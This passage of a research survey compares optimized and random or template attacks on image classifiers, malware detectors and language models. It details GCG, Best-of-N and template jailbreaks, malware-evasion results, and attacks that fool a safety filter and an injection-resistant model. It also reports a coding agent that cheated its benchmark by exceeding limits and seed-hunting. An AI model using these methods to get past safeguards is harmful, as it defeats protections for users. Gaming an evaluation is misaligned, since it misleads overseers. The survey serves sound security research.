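Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures makes the mistakes rarer. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under grid search from 2.8% to 58.9%, and accuracy was 79.9% when the attack was limited to ten random rotations and shifts per picture. The same training hardly helped on ImageNet. A stronger defence for CIFAR-10 was to train the classifier on the worst of ten random changes to each picture and, at test time, take a vote of its predictions on several randomly rotated copies. This raised accuracy under grid search to 82%.

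### How far away the nearest mistake is

The results for rotation do not carry over to changes in individual pixels, for geometric reasons. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) relates a classifier's error rate on noisy pictures to how close its nearest mistake is.

Treat a picture as a point with n coordinates, one for each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the point. Now add random noise that shifts every coordinate independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, whatever the number of coordinates. The classifier makes a mistake when this part is larger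 than d, which happens with probability

m = Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for the distance gives

d = −s · Φ⁻¹(m)

If the noise has s = 0.1 and the error rate m is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(m) is −2.33 and the nearest mistake is 0.23 away. The squared length of the noise is the sum of n squares that average s², so its length is about s√n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 coordinates, which makes the noise about 39 long, or 167 times as long as the shortest change that causes a mistake. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the noise typically moves a colour value by about 25, while the shortest change, if spread evenly over the picture, would move each value by less than 0.2.

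The ratio between the two lengths is √n divided by −Φ⁻¹(m), so it grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. When the noise is √n times as long as the shortest change, s equals d, and a single try succeeds 16% of the time. At least one of ten independent tries succeeds 82% of the time. An attacker who wants decent odds from random noise therefore needs a change roughly √n times as large as an optimizer does, or about 388 times for this picture.

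Making more tries helps only a little. An attacker who can make a million tries needs an error rate of only about one in a million, but the noise must still be 82 times as long as the optimized change. If the noise can be only twice as long as the optimized change, the boundary is 194 standard deviations away, and no realistic number of tries will reach it.

An optimized attack works and random noise fails across a wide range of limits. Above that range both work, so the attacker gains little from a gradient. The range is wide because pictures have many dimensions. In three dimensions, the noise in the example would be only about 0.17 long, shorter than the distance to the boundary. A rotation with two shifts gives the attacker only three things to vary, so guessing wastes little effort, even though the boundary there is far from flat.

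The boundaries of real networks are not flat in pixel space either, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each picture, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and used PGD to look for the nearest mistake. For most pictures, the distance to that mistake was close to the prediction. The largest departure was in a network that used adversarial training, which means training on examples made by PGD, and its mistakes were farther away than predicted.

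The nearest mistake can lie in a direction that random noise practically never takes, and the optimizer's advantage is then even greater than the formula suggests. With noise of s = 0.08 added to one ImageNet picture, a network classified it as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such mistake is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when Ford and colleagues let PGD look for any wrong answer, it found one (an indri, a kind of lemur) at only 0.024.

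The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. If a classifier gets a share m of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, with m below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(m) of a mistake. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender. We should therefore expect tiny adversarial changes to fool a classifier that sometimes fails in noise, even if its boundary isn't strangely shaped.

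### Small changes to pixels

Most research on evasion limits the change to each pixel, usually to 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of n colour values, and all the weights have the same size w, some positive and some negative. An optimizer moves every value by the limit, ε, in the harmful direction, and the effects add up to nεw. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most effects cancel and the typical total is again proportional to the square root of n, at √n · εw. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the optimized change has about 55 times the effect of a random one.

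*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) directly compares random noise with PGD. Random noise within the limit of 8 steps lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.4% to 91.3%, while PGD under the same limit lowered it to 1.3%. On an adversarially trained network, noise lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 84.2% and PGD lowered it to 47.1%. The noise figures are averages over single tries, so repeated tries would do somewhat better. For about a fifth of the pictures, the ordinary network failed on more than 1% of noise samples, so a few hundred tries would fool it on nearly all of those, still far fewer than the 99% of pictures on which PGD fools it.

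The same experiments included a network trained to classify correctly under nearly all random noise. Its accuracy was 93.8% in noise but 0.7% against PGD. If the decision boundary is flat, cutting the error rate in noise from 2% to 0.1% moves the boundary from 2.05s to 3.09s from the input, only about 50% farther. A defender can therefore make mistakes too rare to find by random guessing while leaving them close enough for an optimizer to reach easily.

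An attacker who can see the target's scores may not need the gradient either. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random colour shift as large as the limit allows. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts its colour, and keeps the change if the classifier's score moves towards a mistake. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. This is an optimized attack by the definition used here, since each step builds on the last, but the optimization is very simple.

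On three ordinary ImageNet networks, with a looser limit of 5% of the brightness range (about 13 steps out of 255), Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of pictures. It needed an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the network. On one of them, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the attack's starting pattern of randomly coloured stripes fooled the network on at least half of the pictures before any search began.

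The stripes and squares work well because people chose them to suit the networks being attacked. Most image networks first pass a picture through convolutional filters, which respond to small square patches. A square of one colour completely fills more of these patches than the same number of scattered pixels would. When Andriushchenko and colleagues shifted scattered colour values independently, the attack needed an average of 401 queries on a ResNet-50, compared with 73 for squares.

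Adversarially trained targets are harder. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, ran Square Attack for 5,000 queries and an improved version of PGD for 100 steps on the same networks. These are the accuracies, in percent, for three of them:

| Pictures | Limit per pixel | Unchanged | Square Attack | Gradient attack |
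|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30% of the range | 98.5 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 87.1 | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet | 1.6% | 63.4 | 46.8 | 31.0 |

The gradient attack did better than Square Attack's random search on both sets of photographs. It also took much less computation, equivalent to about 300 classifications per picture compared with 5,000, though it requires access to the gradient. The random search did better only on digits, where the limit is loosest. This fits the second explanation, but the three rows differ in much more than the limit.

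Random search sometimes beats a gradient attack because some defences make a network's gradients close to zero or misleading, which stops the gradient attack without removing the mistakes. Against one such CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 89.5% under Croce and Hein's standard gradient attack and 35.8% under Square Attack, a random search. A gradient attack that used a different measure of error reduced accuracy to 0.0%. In such cases, random search's win over a poorly aimed gradient attack is weak evidence that mistakes are common.

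*RobustBlack* (Djilani, 2024) tested thirteen other attacks that lack access to the weights, including some that transfer changes from a surrogate model. Even the most advanced also struggled against simple adversarially trained networks.

The best current defences still leave mistakes for an optimizer to find. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks with Square Attack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks. In April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 entry had 93.7% accuracy on unchanged pictures and 73.7% under attack. An ordinary network had 94.8% and 0.0%, and the adversarially trained network from 2017 had 87.1% and 44.0%. The best model for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 fell from 75.2% to 42.7%. Eight years of defensive work have made small harmful changes much rarer, but an optimizer still finds one for about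 a fifth of CIFAR-10 pictures at a size limit where random noise has almost no effect.

Adding more attacks to PGD makes a modest difference. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which used a perturbation limit of 4/255, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of eleven of RobustBench's ImageNet classifiers by 2 to 6 percentage points more than 100-step PGD did.

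### Adding harmless content to malware

An attack on a malware detector has to keep the program working, so most attacks add bytes that never run or rewrite bytes that the operating system ignores. Researchers often test these attacks on MalConv, a neural network that reads up to two megabytes of a file's raw bytes. It divides the file into pieces of 500 bytes, and each of its 128 filters passes on only its strongest response. This means at most 128 pieces affect the verdict, and added content can take the place of the malicious program's pieces among them.

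Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, appended bytes to 400 malicious files that MalConv had caught. They compared random bytes, bytes copied from the beginning of harmless programs, and bytes adjusted by a single gradient step. These were the evasion rates against a version of MalConv trained on 12.5 million files:

| Bytes added | Random | Copied from harmless programs | Gradient step |
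|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 1% | 71% |

A limit of ten thousand bytes is fairly tight, at most half a percent of what MalConv can read, and the heuristic attacks fail under it. Against a version trained on only about 8,600 files, copied bytes succeeded 9% of the time and the gradient step 1%, so neither was much use.

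Optimized attacks can succeed with very small changes. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) describes one that evaded MalConv in more than 86% of cases by changing only the DOS header, the section at the start of every Windows program left over from an older operating system. MalConv had come to rely partly on this header, much as an image classifier can learn to recognize cows by the grass around them.

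With a looser limit on added bytes, ready-made harmless content becomes useful. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, added sections from harmless programs to malware to evade a detector built from decision trees. The attack needed between 10 and 500 queries and added 700 kilobytes on average. Similar attacks that design their own bytes typically need tens of thousands of queries. The paper's gradient attack on neural-network detectors added at most four kilobytes and lowered detection rates within 5 to 20 steps.

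This attack is not purely heuristic, because it chose its content with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful candidates. The two attacks also had different targets. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker with room for large additions can succeed with crude starting material and a brief search, but not whether harmless content picked at random would work as well. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) balances the size of the addition against the chance of evasion, and its attacks work even when the detector returns only a verdict without a score.

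Demetrio and colleagues also modified a copy of the Petya ransomware to evade their own decision-tree detector, then uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that runs many commercial scanners. They had not tuned the file against those scanners, but the number that flagged it fell from 59 to 40. This is only one example, but it shows that the modified file also evaded some products in use.

Adding harmless content to a malicious file works against detectors that weigh signs of harmlessness against signs of malice. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that an attacker can add enough harmless features to MalConv's input to outweigh the malicious ones, and proposes a version of the detector that counts only evidence of malice. Adding harmless content should then make no difference, however much the attacker adds.

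### When somebody is looking

One objection is that large changes are easy to see. Anyone can tell that a photograph is speckled or tilted, so an attack that needs such changes may seem like a weaker threat than one nobody could notice.

How noticeable a change is matters only if someone is looking. A person who runs a program doesn't read its bytes and won't notice 700 kilobytes of content that never runs. On a website that automatically screens millions of uploads, the classifier may decide before any human sees a picture. Demetrio and colleagues point out that the usual limits on pixel changes may have no practical meaning for non-image files, where the attacker has to preserve what the file does.

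Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Tilting a photograph by 20 degrees changes many of its pixels by large amounts, but people still recognise the object, and the tilt looks like the result of careless camera handling rather than an attack. Heavy noise, by contrast, can make the picture useless to the attacker.

Where a person or a filter does check the inputs, the attacker can change less, and optimization becomes worthwhile again. A defender can also rule out some of the changes without human review, for instance by straightening photographs before classifying them or by ignoring parts of a file that never run. Such measures block only the changes the defender has anticipated. Engstrom and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand small pixel changes still fell to 19.4% accuracy after ten random rotations and shifts.

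## Third explanation: text optimizers search badly and for the wrong target

According to the third explanation, optimized attacks on language models are weak optimizers, and the score they improve is a poor proxy for a harmful answer. An attacker who runs PGD on an image can be fairly confident that no other gradient attack would do much better, but nobody can be that confident about text. When a stock template does as well as an optimized text attack, that is therefore little evidence of how well the best possible prompt would do.

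When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is bad. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) distinguished the two cases by testing attacks on problems known to have a solution. The researchers used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce an unlikely token. They then ran two optimizers, ARCA and GBDA, over the same set of possible texts. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to adjust, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. By contrast, on four models that accept images as well as text, PGD on the image produced the target toxic output every time.

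### How greedy coordinate gradient works

GCG came out a month later and searches much better than those two. It needs a score that it can compute quickly. Scoring the harmfulness of the answer would mean having the model write one out for every candidate prompt, so Zou and colleagues score only the beginning. They choose an affirmative opening that repeats the request ("Sure, here is", followed by whatever the user asked for) and adjust the suffix to make that opening more likely. If x is the whole prompt and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the opening, the loss is

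L(x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_{H−1})

A single pass through the model computes every term in the loss. Zou and colleagues expected that a model that had begun to comply would continue. They made the target opening repeat the request because a suffix could get "Sure" alone by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

Each step of the search works as follows:

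1. Compute a gradient that estimates, for each of the suffix's 20 positions and each token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token stood there.
2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each altered suffix to get its true loss.
4. Continue from the altered suffix with the lowest loss.

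The standard run repeats this 500 times. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are 640,000 possible swaps at each step, and the gradient eliminates more than 99% of them without a trial. Calculating the gradient is also a small part of the computation. If it takes as much as three runs of the model, the 512 trials account for over 99% of the total.

Small changes to this method have large effects. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, differs from GCG mainly in picking one position per step and testing swaps only there. With the same number of trials per step, it made the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna model produce a given harmful text word for word in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG. On Llama 2, the figures were 3% and 57%. If such a small change helps this much, AutoPrompt was far from the best possible algorithm, and GCG may be too.

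### The gradient is a poor guide to token swaps

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its embedding. If e_i is the embedding of the token now at position i and e_v is that of a possible replacement, GCG estimates the change in the loss as

ΔL ≈ ∇L · (e_v − e_i)

This estimate extends the slope at the current token in a straight line. PGD also relies on the slope, but it may move a pixel by only 2 brightness steps out of 255 before computing the slope again. A swap has to go all the way to another token, but the estimate is most accurate close to the starting point, as *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out.

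*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies another flaw in the formula, which mixes the direction of a swap with its length. Suppose the slope has length 1. A token at distance 1 that lies directly downhill gets a predicted gain of 1. A token at distance 3 that lies 60 degrees away from downhill gets 3 × cos 60°, or 1.5. GCG therefore ranks the second token higher, even though that swap goes mostly sideways and the estimate is less reliable at that distance.

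In *ADAPT* (2026), Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins measured how much this error matters. They used GCG to look for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2, a small Google model. For 50 such features, they sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and recorded which swaps helped. A token near the bottom of this list was about as likely to help as one near the top. However, the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks, so the gradient contains some information. The errors may be different when the goal is a jailbreak.

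GCG works despite these errors because it uses the gradient only to propose swaps, then chooses between them using the true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the exact gradient with an approximation that takes less compute. The search can still get stuck, because GCG changes one token at a time and always takes the best swap it has tested. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the runs often ended at quite different levels of activation.

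### A low loss does not mean a harmful answer

Even a perfect search would give poor results if it had the wrong target. Suppose the attacker wants the model to begin its response with a particular 20 tokens. With suffix A, the model gives the first token a probability of 5% and each later one 99%. With suffix B, it gives every token 80%. GCG selects A because its loss is 3.2, compared with 4.5 for B. But with A, the model starts with a different token 95% of the time and may refuse, while with B it starts with the intended token 80% of the time and may go on to comply in slightly different words.

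*AmpleGCG* (2024) found that suffixes with a low loss were more likely to work against Llama 2, but some failed because the first token of the target response was still improbable and the model opened with a refusal. At each step, GCG also discarded suffixes with a higher loss that would have succeeded. *Don't Say No* (2024) likewise reports that the suffix with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate.

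The model can also produce the opening and then give a useless answer. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on four open-weight models and labelled the answers by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed. As the loss fell, refusals became rarer, but incomplete, off-topic and sarcastic answers became more common, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. To rule out bad search as the cause, they wrote the opening into the model's answer themselves, which brings the loss to zero. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher.

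The standard opening is also harder to produce than it needs to be. Llama 3 usually starts an answer with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues removed "Sure" from the target, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often. They then automated the choice of opening by taking candidates from uncensored models and keeping those that the attacked model was already fairly likely to use and that led to full answers when inserted at the start of its response. With these openings, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70%, so most of its failures on this model came from the target text. The rate reached 80% when GCG optimized the whole prompt instead of just a suffix.

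A more direct remedy is to score the answer itself. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed words in the request and kept the versions whose answers a small model rated most harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B, this attack succeeded on 66% of requests, compared with 30% for GCG. The two attacks also search in different ways, so the choice of score may explain only part of the gap.

Minimizing the loss is also a poor goal for an attacker who wants to use the suffix on a different model. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on four open models and tested it on others as the run progressed. Its success on the other models rose during the first half of the run and then declined, probably because the suffix had become too specific to the original four.

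### Random search from a human template

Prompt random search doesn't use gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) adapted the idea behind Square Attack to text in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They first wrote a template by hand, with rules about how the model should begin and structure its answer, and refined the rules one by one on GPT-3.5. The attack puts the request into the template and adds a suffix of 25 tokens. The algorithm then changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and keeps the change if it makes the first word of the desired opening more likely. It repeats this up to 10,000 times. The attacker needs to see only that word's probability, which some commercial services revealed. The search for a harder request can also start from a suffix that worked on an easy one.

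This is an optimized attack by the definition used here, but much of it was done by hand. Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote the template for targets that resisted the standard one. The template's rules already hold the model to the request, which probably explains why they could score the first word alone, a target Zou and colleagues had rejected as too easy to satisfy. The attack succeeded on every test request against many leading models of the time. This does not show that random changes search better than gradients, because GCG had no such template to start from.

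In tests by Zou and colleagues, some requests failed on GPT-3.5 even with GCG suffixes. Nearly all of them worked after one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds on each, rewording the readable part of the prompt. The suffixes had been computed on other models, so this was not GCG at full strength.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the published text optimizers were far from the best possible. It gave a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 earlier attacks, along with a script that tests a new attack under a fixed compute budget. The agent wrote only algorithms that search for attack prompts, never the prompts themselves. It studied the results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it, looked at the loss and tried again, for 100 rounds or more. People stepped in only if it got stuck or started to cheat.

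The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that filters messages for other models by judging whether they break a safety policy. The attack adds 30 tokens to a harmful message to make the filter skip its reasoning and call the message safe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 others, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for each attack. The table compares the best algorithm from each of two independent runs with three of the earlier attacks, all related to GCG.

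| Algorithm | Success on the 40 test requests | Loss on the training request | Loss on the test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, second run | 80% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Agent, first run | 75% | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| I-GCG, the best earlier attack | 48% | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| MAC | 40% | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| TAO | 30% | 0.01 | 1.23 |

The earlier attacks had lower losses on the training request but much higher losses on the others. This is a sign of overfitting, though with only one training request, some of the difference may be chance. The agent's two results are also the best of many attempts, chosen by success on the test requests, which inflates them somewhat. Even so, a gap of 32 points is too large to be explained by luck, and the two runs used quite different algorithms to reach their results.

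In a second experiment, the agent worked on finding 15 tokens that make a model output a given sequence of 10 random tokens. A random sequence has no meaning to exploit, so the loss should reflect only the quality of the search. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned the settings of the 25 best older attacks with Optuna, an automatic tuning program, running 100 trials on each. The agent beat the best of these tuned attacks by its sixth attempt and eventually reached a loss about ten times lower.

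The researchers then tried the new algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. The attacker had to make it output a specific word instead of answering the user. On 50 test cases, the best of the tuned older attacks succeeded 82% of the time, and the agent's best algorithm succeeded every time. The agent had developed its algorithms on other models and for another task, so their success did not come just from adapting to this target.

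The agent's algorithms did better in some settings, but not on random tokens with Llama 2, where its two best algorithms ended with average losses of 4.2 and 4.5, while GCG with tuned settings reached 3.1.

Most of the agent's progress came from existing methods. In the first safeguard run, it combined MAC, which averages the gradient over several steps, with a rule from *TAO-Attack* for scoring a swap's direction separately from its length. In the random-token experiment, its best algorithms built on a method that treats each position as a blend of many tokens, adjusts the blend with small gradient steps and gradually narrows it to a single token. The small steps let the search use the gradient over short distances, where it is more accurate. The agent then adjusted settings over dozens of versions. Its few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stuck search moving, such as changing some tokens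 at random and restarting from there. When the researchers provided only GCG and internet access, the agent's best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library.

Late in the first safeguard run, the agent also cheated by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, looking for lucky random seeds and starting each search from the previous best suffix. The training loss dropped sharply, but the results on the test requests did not improve.

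### How the better optimizers compare with human prompts

Anyone could have built better attacks from the published ones, so experiments that compared templates with GCG underestimated what optimization can do. Tuning GCG's settings alone cut its average loss on random tokens from 4.43 to 3.26. A template that matches standard GCG may do worse than a tuned version or one of the agent's algorithms.

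That remains a guess, because *Claudini* compares optimizers only with one another. Its library included prompt random search, whose average loss of 12.33 was nearly three times GCG's. But *Claudini* had removed that attack's template and first-word target, so the poor result suggests that the attack owes its success largely to those two parts. *Claudini* did not test a good collection of human prompts on the same targets with the same budget.

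Human-written prompts might have done well. In the random-token task, the suffix is longer than the ten-token target, so a person could write out the target and ask the model to repeat it. Of the agents the researchers tried, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put the target into the suffix at the start. This got a test loss of 0.04, lower than any of the real algorithms, but the researchers excluded it as a shortcut. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the optimizers did much better than this shortcut, and many of the suffixes they found contained fragments that read like human-written instructions.

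In both real attack tests, the goal was also a fixed output, either a "safe" verdict or a single word. The loss measures exactly that output, so these tests show the benefit of better search but don't address the problem of the wrong target. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants a long and accurate answer, so a better search for an affirmative opening may do little more than reduce refusals.

All of the agent's best algorithms need the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues recommend searching over ordinary text instead. Their search, in which a language model suggests changes to the most successful prompts so far, succeeded in 96% of cases against Meta-SecAlign when the model was an agent with tools. That test differs too much from *Claudini*'s to show which attack is stronger, but it shows that a text optimizer can be effective without a gradient or a fixed opening.

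## Fourth explanation: repeated attempts do most of the work

A language model may refuse a request and then comply when it gets the same request again. It writes its answer one token at a time and normally picks each token at random, favoring likelier ones. The fourth explanation is that this randomness gives a patient attacker most of the benefit of optimization. Someone who sends a crude prompt a thousand times gets a thousand answers and needs only one to be harmful. Many optimized attacks also collect an answer at every step, so part of their success may come from the extra tries rather than from better prompts.

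### How success grows with the number of tries

Suppose that each try has probability p of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all of n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

S(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try succeeds with a small probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is close to 1 − e⁻ᵖⁿ, which depends only on the product of p and n. Refining a prompt until p doubles therefore helps about as much as sending the original prompt twice as many times. An attacker needs about 0.7/p tries for an even chance of success and 3/p for a 95% chance. For a request that works one time in a thousand, that means about 700 and 3,000 tries.

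Success on a whole set of requests rises more slowly because some requests are much harder than others. If p is 50% for every request, only one request in 1,024 still fails after ten tries. Now suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its average is still 50%. The share of requests that still fail is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

That is 9% after ten tries and 1% after a hundred. The easy requests succeed almost at once, and the attacker uses the remaining tries on the hard ones.

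Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived the general rule in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. After n tries, the requests that still fail are mostly those whose chance of success per try, p, is below about 1/n. If the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to xᵇ, then the share that still fail falls roughly in proportion to n⁻ᵇ, which is a power law. Under mild conditions, a power law can only come from a distribution with this shape near zero. With b = 0.4, making ten times as many tries still leaves about 40% of the failures.

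### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, showed how far repetition can go. They ran the attack, which scrambles letters and capitals afresh on every try, on 159 HarmBench requests against leading models of the time:

| Tries per request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 78% |

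Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once without changes. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests against a Llama 3 model with Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to stop when it starts to produce harmful content. On GPT-4o, a run of 100 tries cost about $9 and one of 10,000 cost $866.

The random alterations contribute more than plain repetition does. With 500 tries each, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones on three leading models. Randomness in the answers mattered less. When Hughes and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the model nearly always picks the most likely token, the success rate fell by 1 to 28 percentage points. The successful prompts were unreliable, producing a harmful answer only about 30% of the time when sent again at the normal temperature. They still worked far more often than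 the original requests, so some alterations do make a prompt more effective, and the attacker finds them by chance.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate on most models followed a power law closely enough to predict the result of 10,000 text attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack had succeeded on every request to that model within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no nearly hopeless requests to slow the rise.

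Repetition can also change which attack looks best. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random text changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better on the first attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM had been trained against Llama 3 8B, so the GPT-4.1-mini results show how well its suffixes transfer to a different model. On the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 100%, compared with 98% for random changes. Trained attackers can also benefit from repetition. A third attack, in which a trained model rewrites the whole request in varied ways, succeeded on practically every request on GPT-4.1-mini.

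In September 2026, Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, challenged the power law. In this model, the chance that a randomly altered request succeeds is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

where α is the request's basic resistance, η is an extra barrier that depends on the alteration, and T is the temperature. Five numbers describe how α and η vary. Together they imply that extremely small values of p are rarer than a power law requires, so b should grow as the attack continues. In the experiments it rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Biroli fitted the five numbers using 100 alterations of each request and predicted how many requests would survive up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the power law that Feng and colleagues use.

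Most of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, but a smaller test with altered letters showed the same pattern. The main judge is a bigger worry, because people who checked answers from one of the models agreed with only 14% of its "harmful" verdicts, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. The predictions held under both judges, but the success rates depend heavily on which judge is used.

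*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that adding an adversarial instruction to the prompt changes the slow growth into exponential growth. Biroli also saw exponential growth late in the attack but attributes it to the small test set, because once only the hardest request is left, failures fall as (1 − p)ⁿ for that request. Both accounts may be right, since an added instruction that lifts every request's p well above zero would produce exponential growth on a test set of any size.

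### What a step of optimization costs

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) compared the value of optimizing a prompt with that of sampling more answers. They ran five optimized attacks on four open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. They kept the prompt from every optimization step and sampled many answers to each. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful), and scores above 0.5 counted as successes. They could then calculate what any combination of steps and answers would have achieved.

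One step of GCG, which tests hundreds of token swaps, took as much computation as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens each. For the other attacks, the equivalent ranged from 35 to 392 answers. Yet GCG normally samples only one answer, at the end, and uses more than 99.99% of its computation on the search.

Sampling more answers raised success by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computation. An attacker could match the original success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation by taking fewer steps and sampling more answers, usually 100 to 200. For higher success rates, the best number of answers was close to 500, the most that Beyer and colleagues tried in this comparison. Sampling all the answers at the last prompt worked about as well as spreading them over the run.

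The repeated-trial formula shows why. A run of 250 GCG steps takes as much computation as 250 × 92 = 23,000 answers. If a plain request has p = 0.1%, the chance that at least one of those answers is harmful is

1 − 0.999²³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9999999999

so optimization has almost nothing left to add. If p is exactly zero, 23,000 answers achieve nothing, and the attacker has to change the prompt. The turning point is around p = 1/23,000, where plain sampling succeeds 63% of the time.

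This calculation covers only computation. Rate limits may prevent an attacker from making 23,000 calls, and the attacker also needs a way to identify the harmful answers. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, the classifier that did this accounted for 95% of the cost on the cheaper models.

### What optimization improves

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) describes PAIR, an attack in which an attacker model rewrites each failed prompt after receiving the target's answer and a judge's score. PAIR might succeed because this feedback improves the prompts, or simply because the attacker model gets twenty tries.

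To separate these two effects, Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 answers to the prompt from each step and compared their success rate with that of the attack's first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR produced consistently better prompts as the run went on. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts from handwritten templates, improved clearly on just one of the four models. On two others, the templates worked so well from the start that little was left to improve. Most of AutoDAN's success on those two models therefore came from the templates, which are a heuristic. The PAIR test used Vicuna 13B, a 2023 model, as the attacker, and a newer model might learn more from the feedback.

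GCG also improved in fewer ways than its rising success rate suggests. The answers fell roughly into three groups: refusals, compliant answers that were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. As GCG ran, the models refused less often, but on three of the four models the harmful share of the compliant answers hardly changed. A variant called REINFORCE-GCG, which rewards harmful answers directly, showed the same pattern even when it used the same judge as the final test. Beyer and colleagues could not explain this result, which suggests that replacing the affirmative opening with a better target does not always solve the problem of the wrong target.

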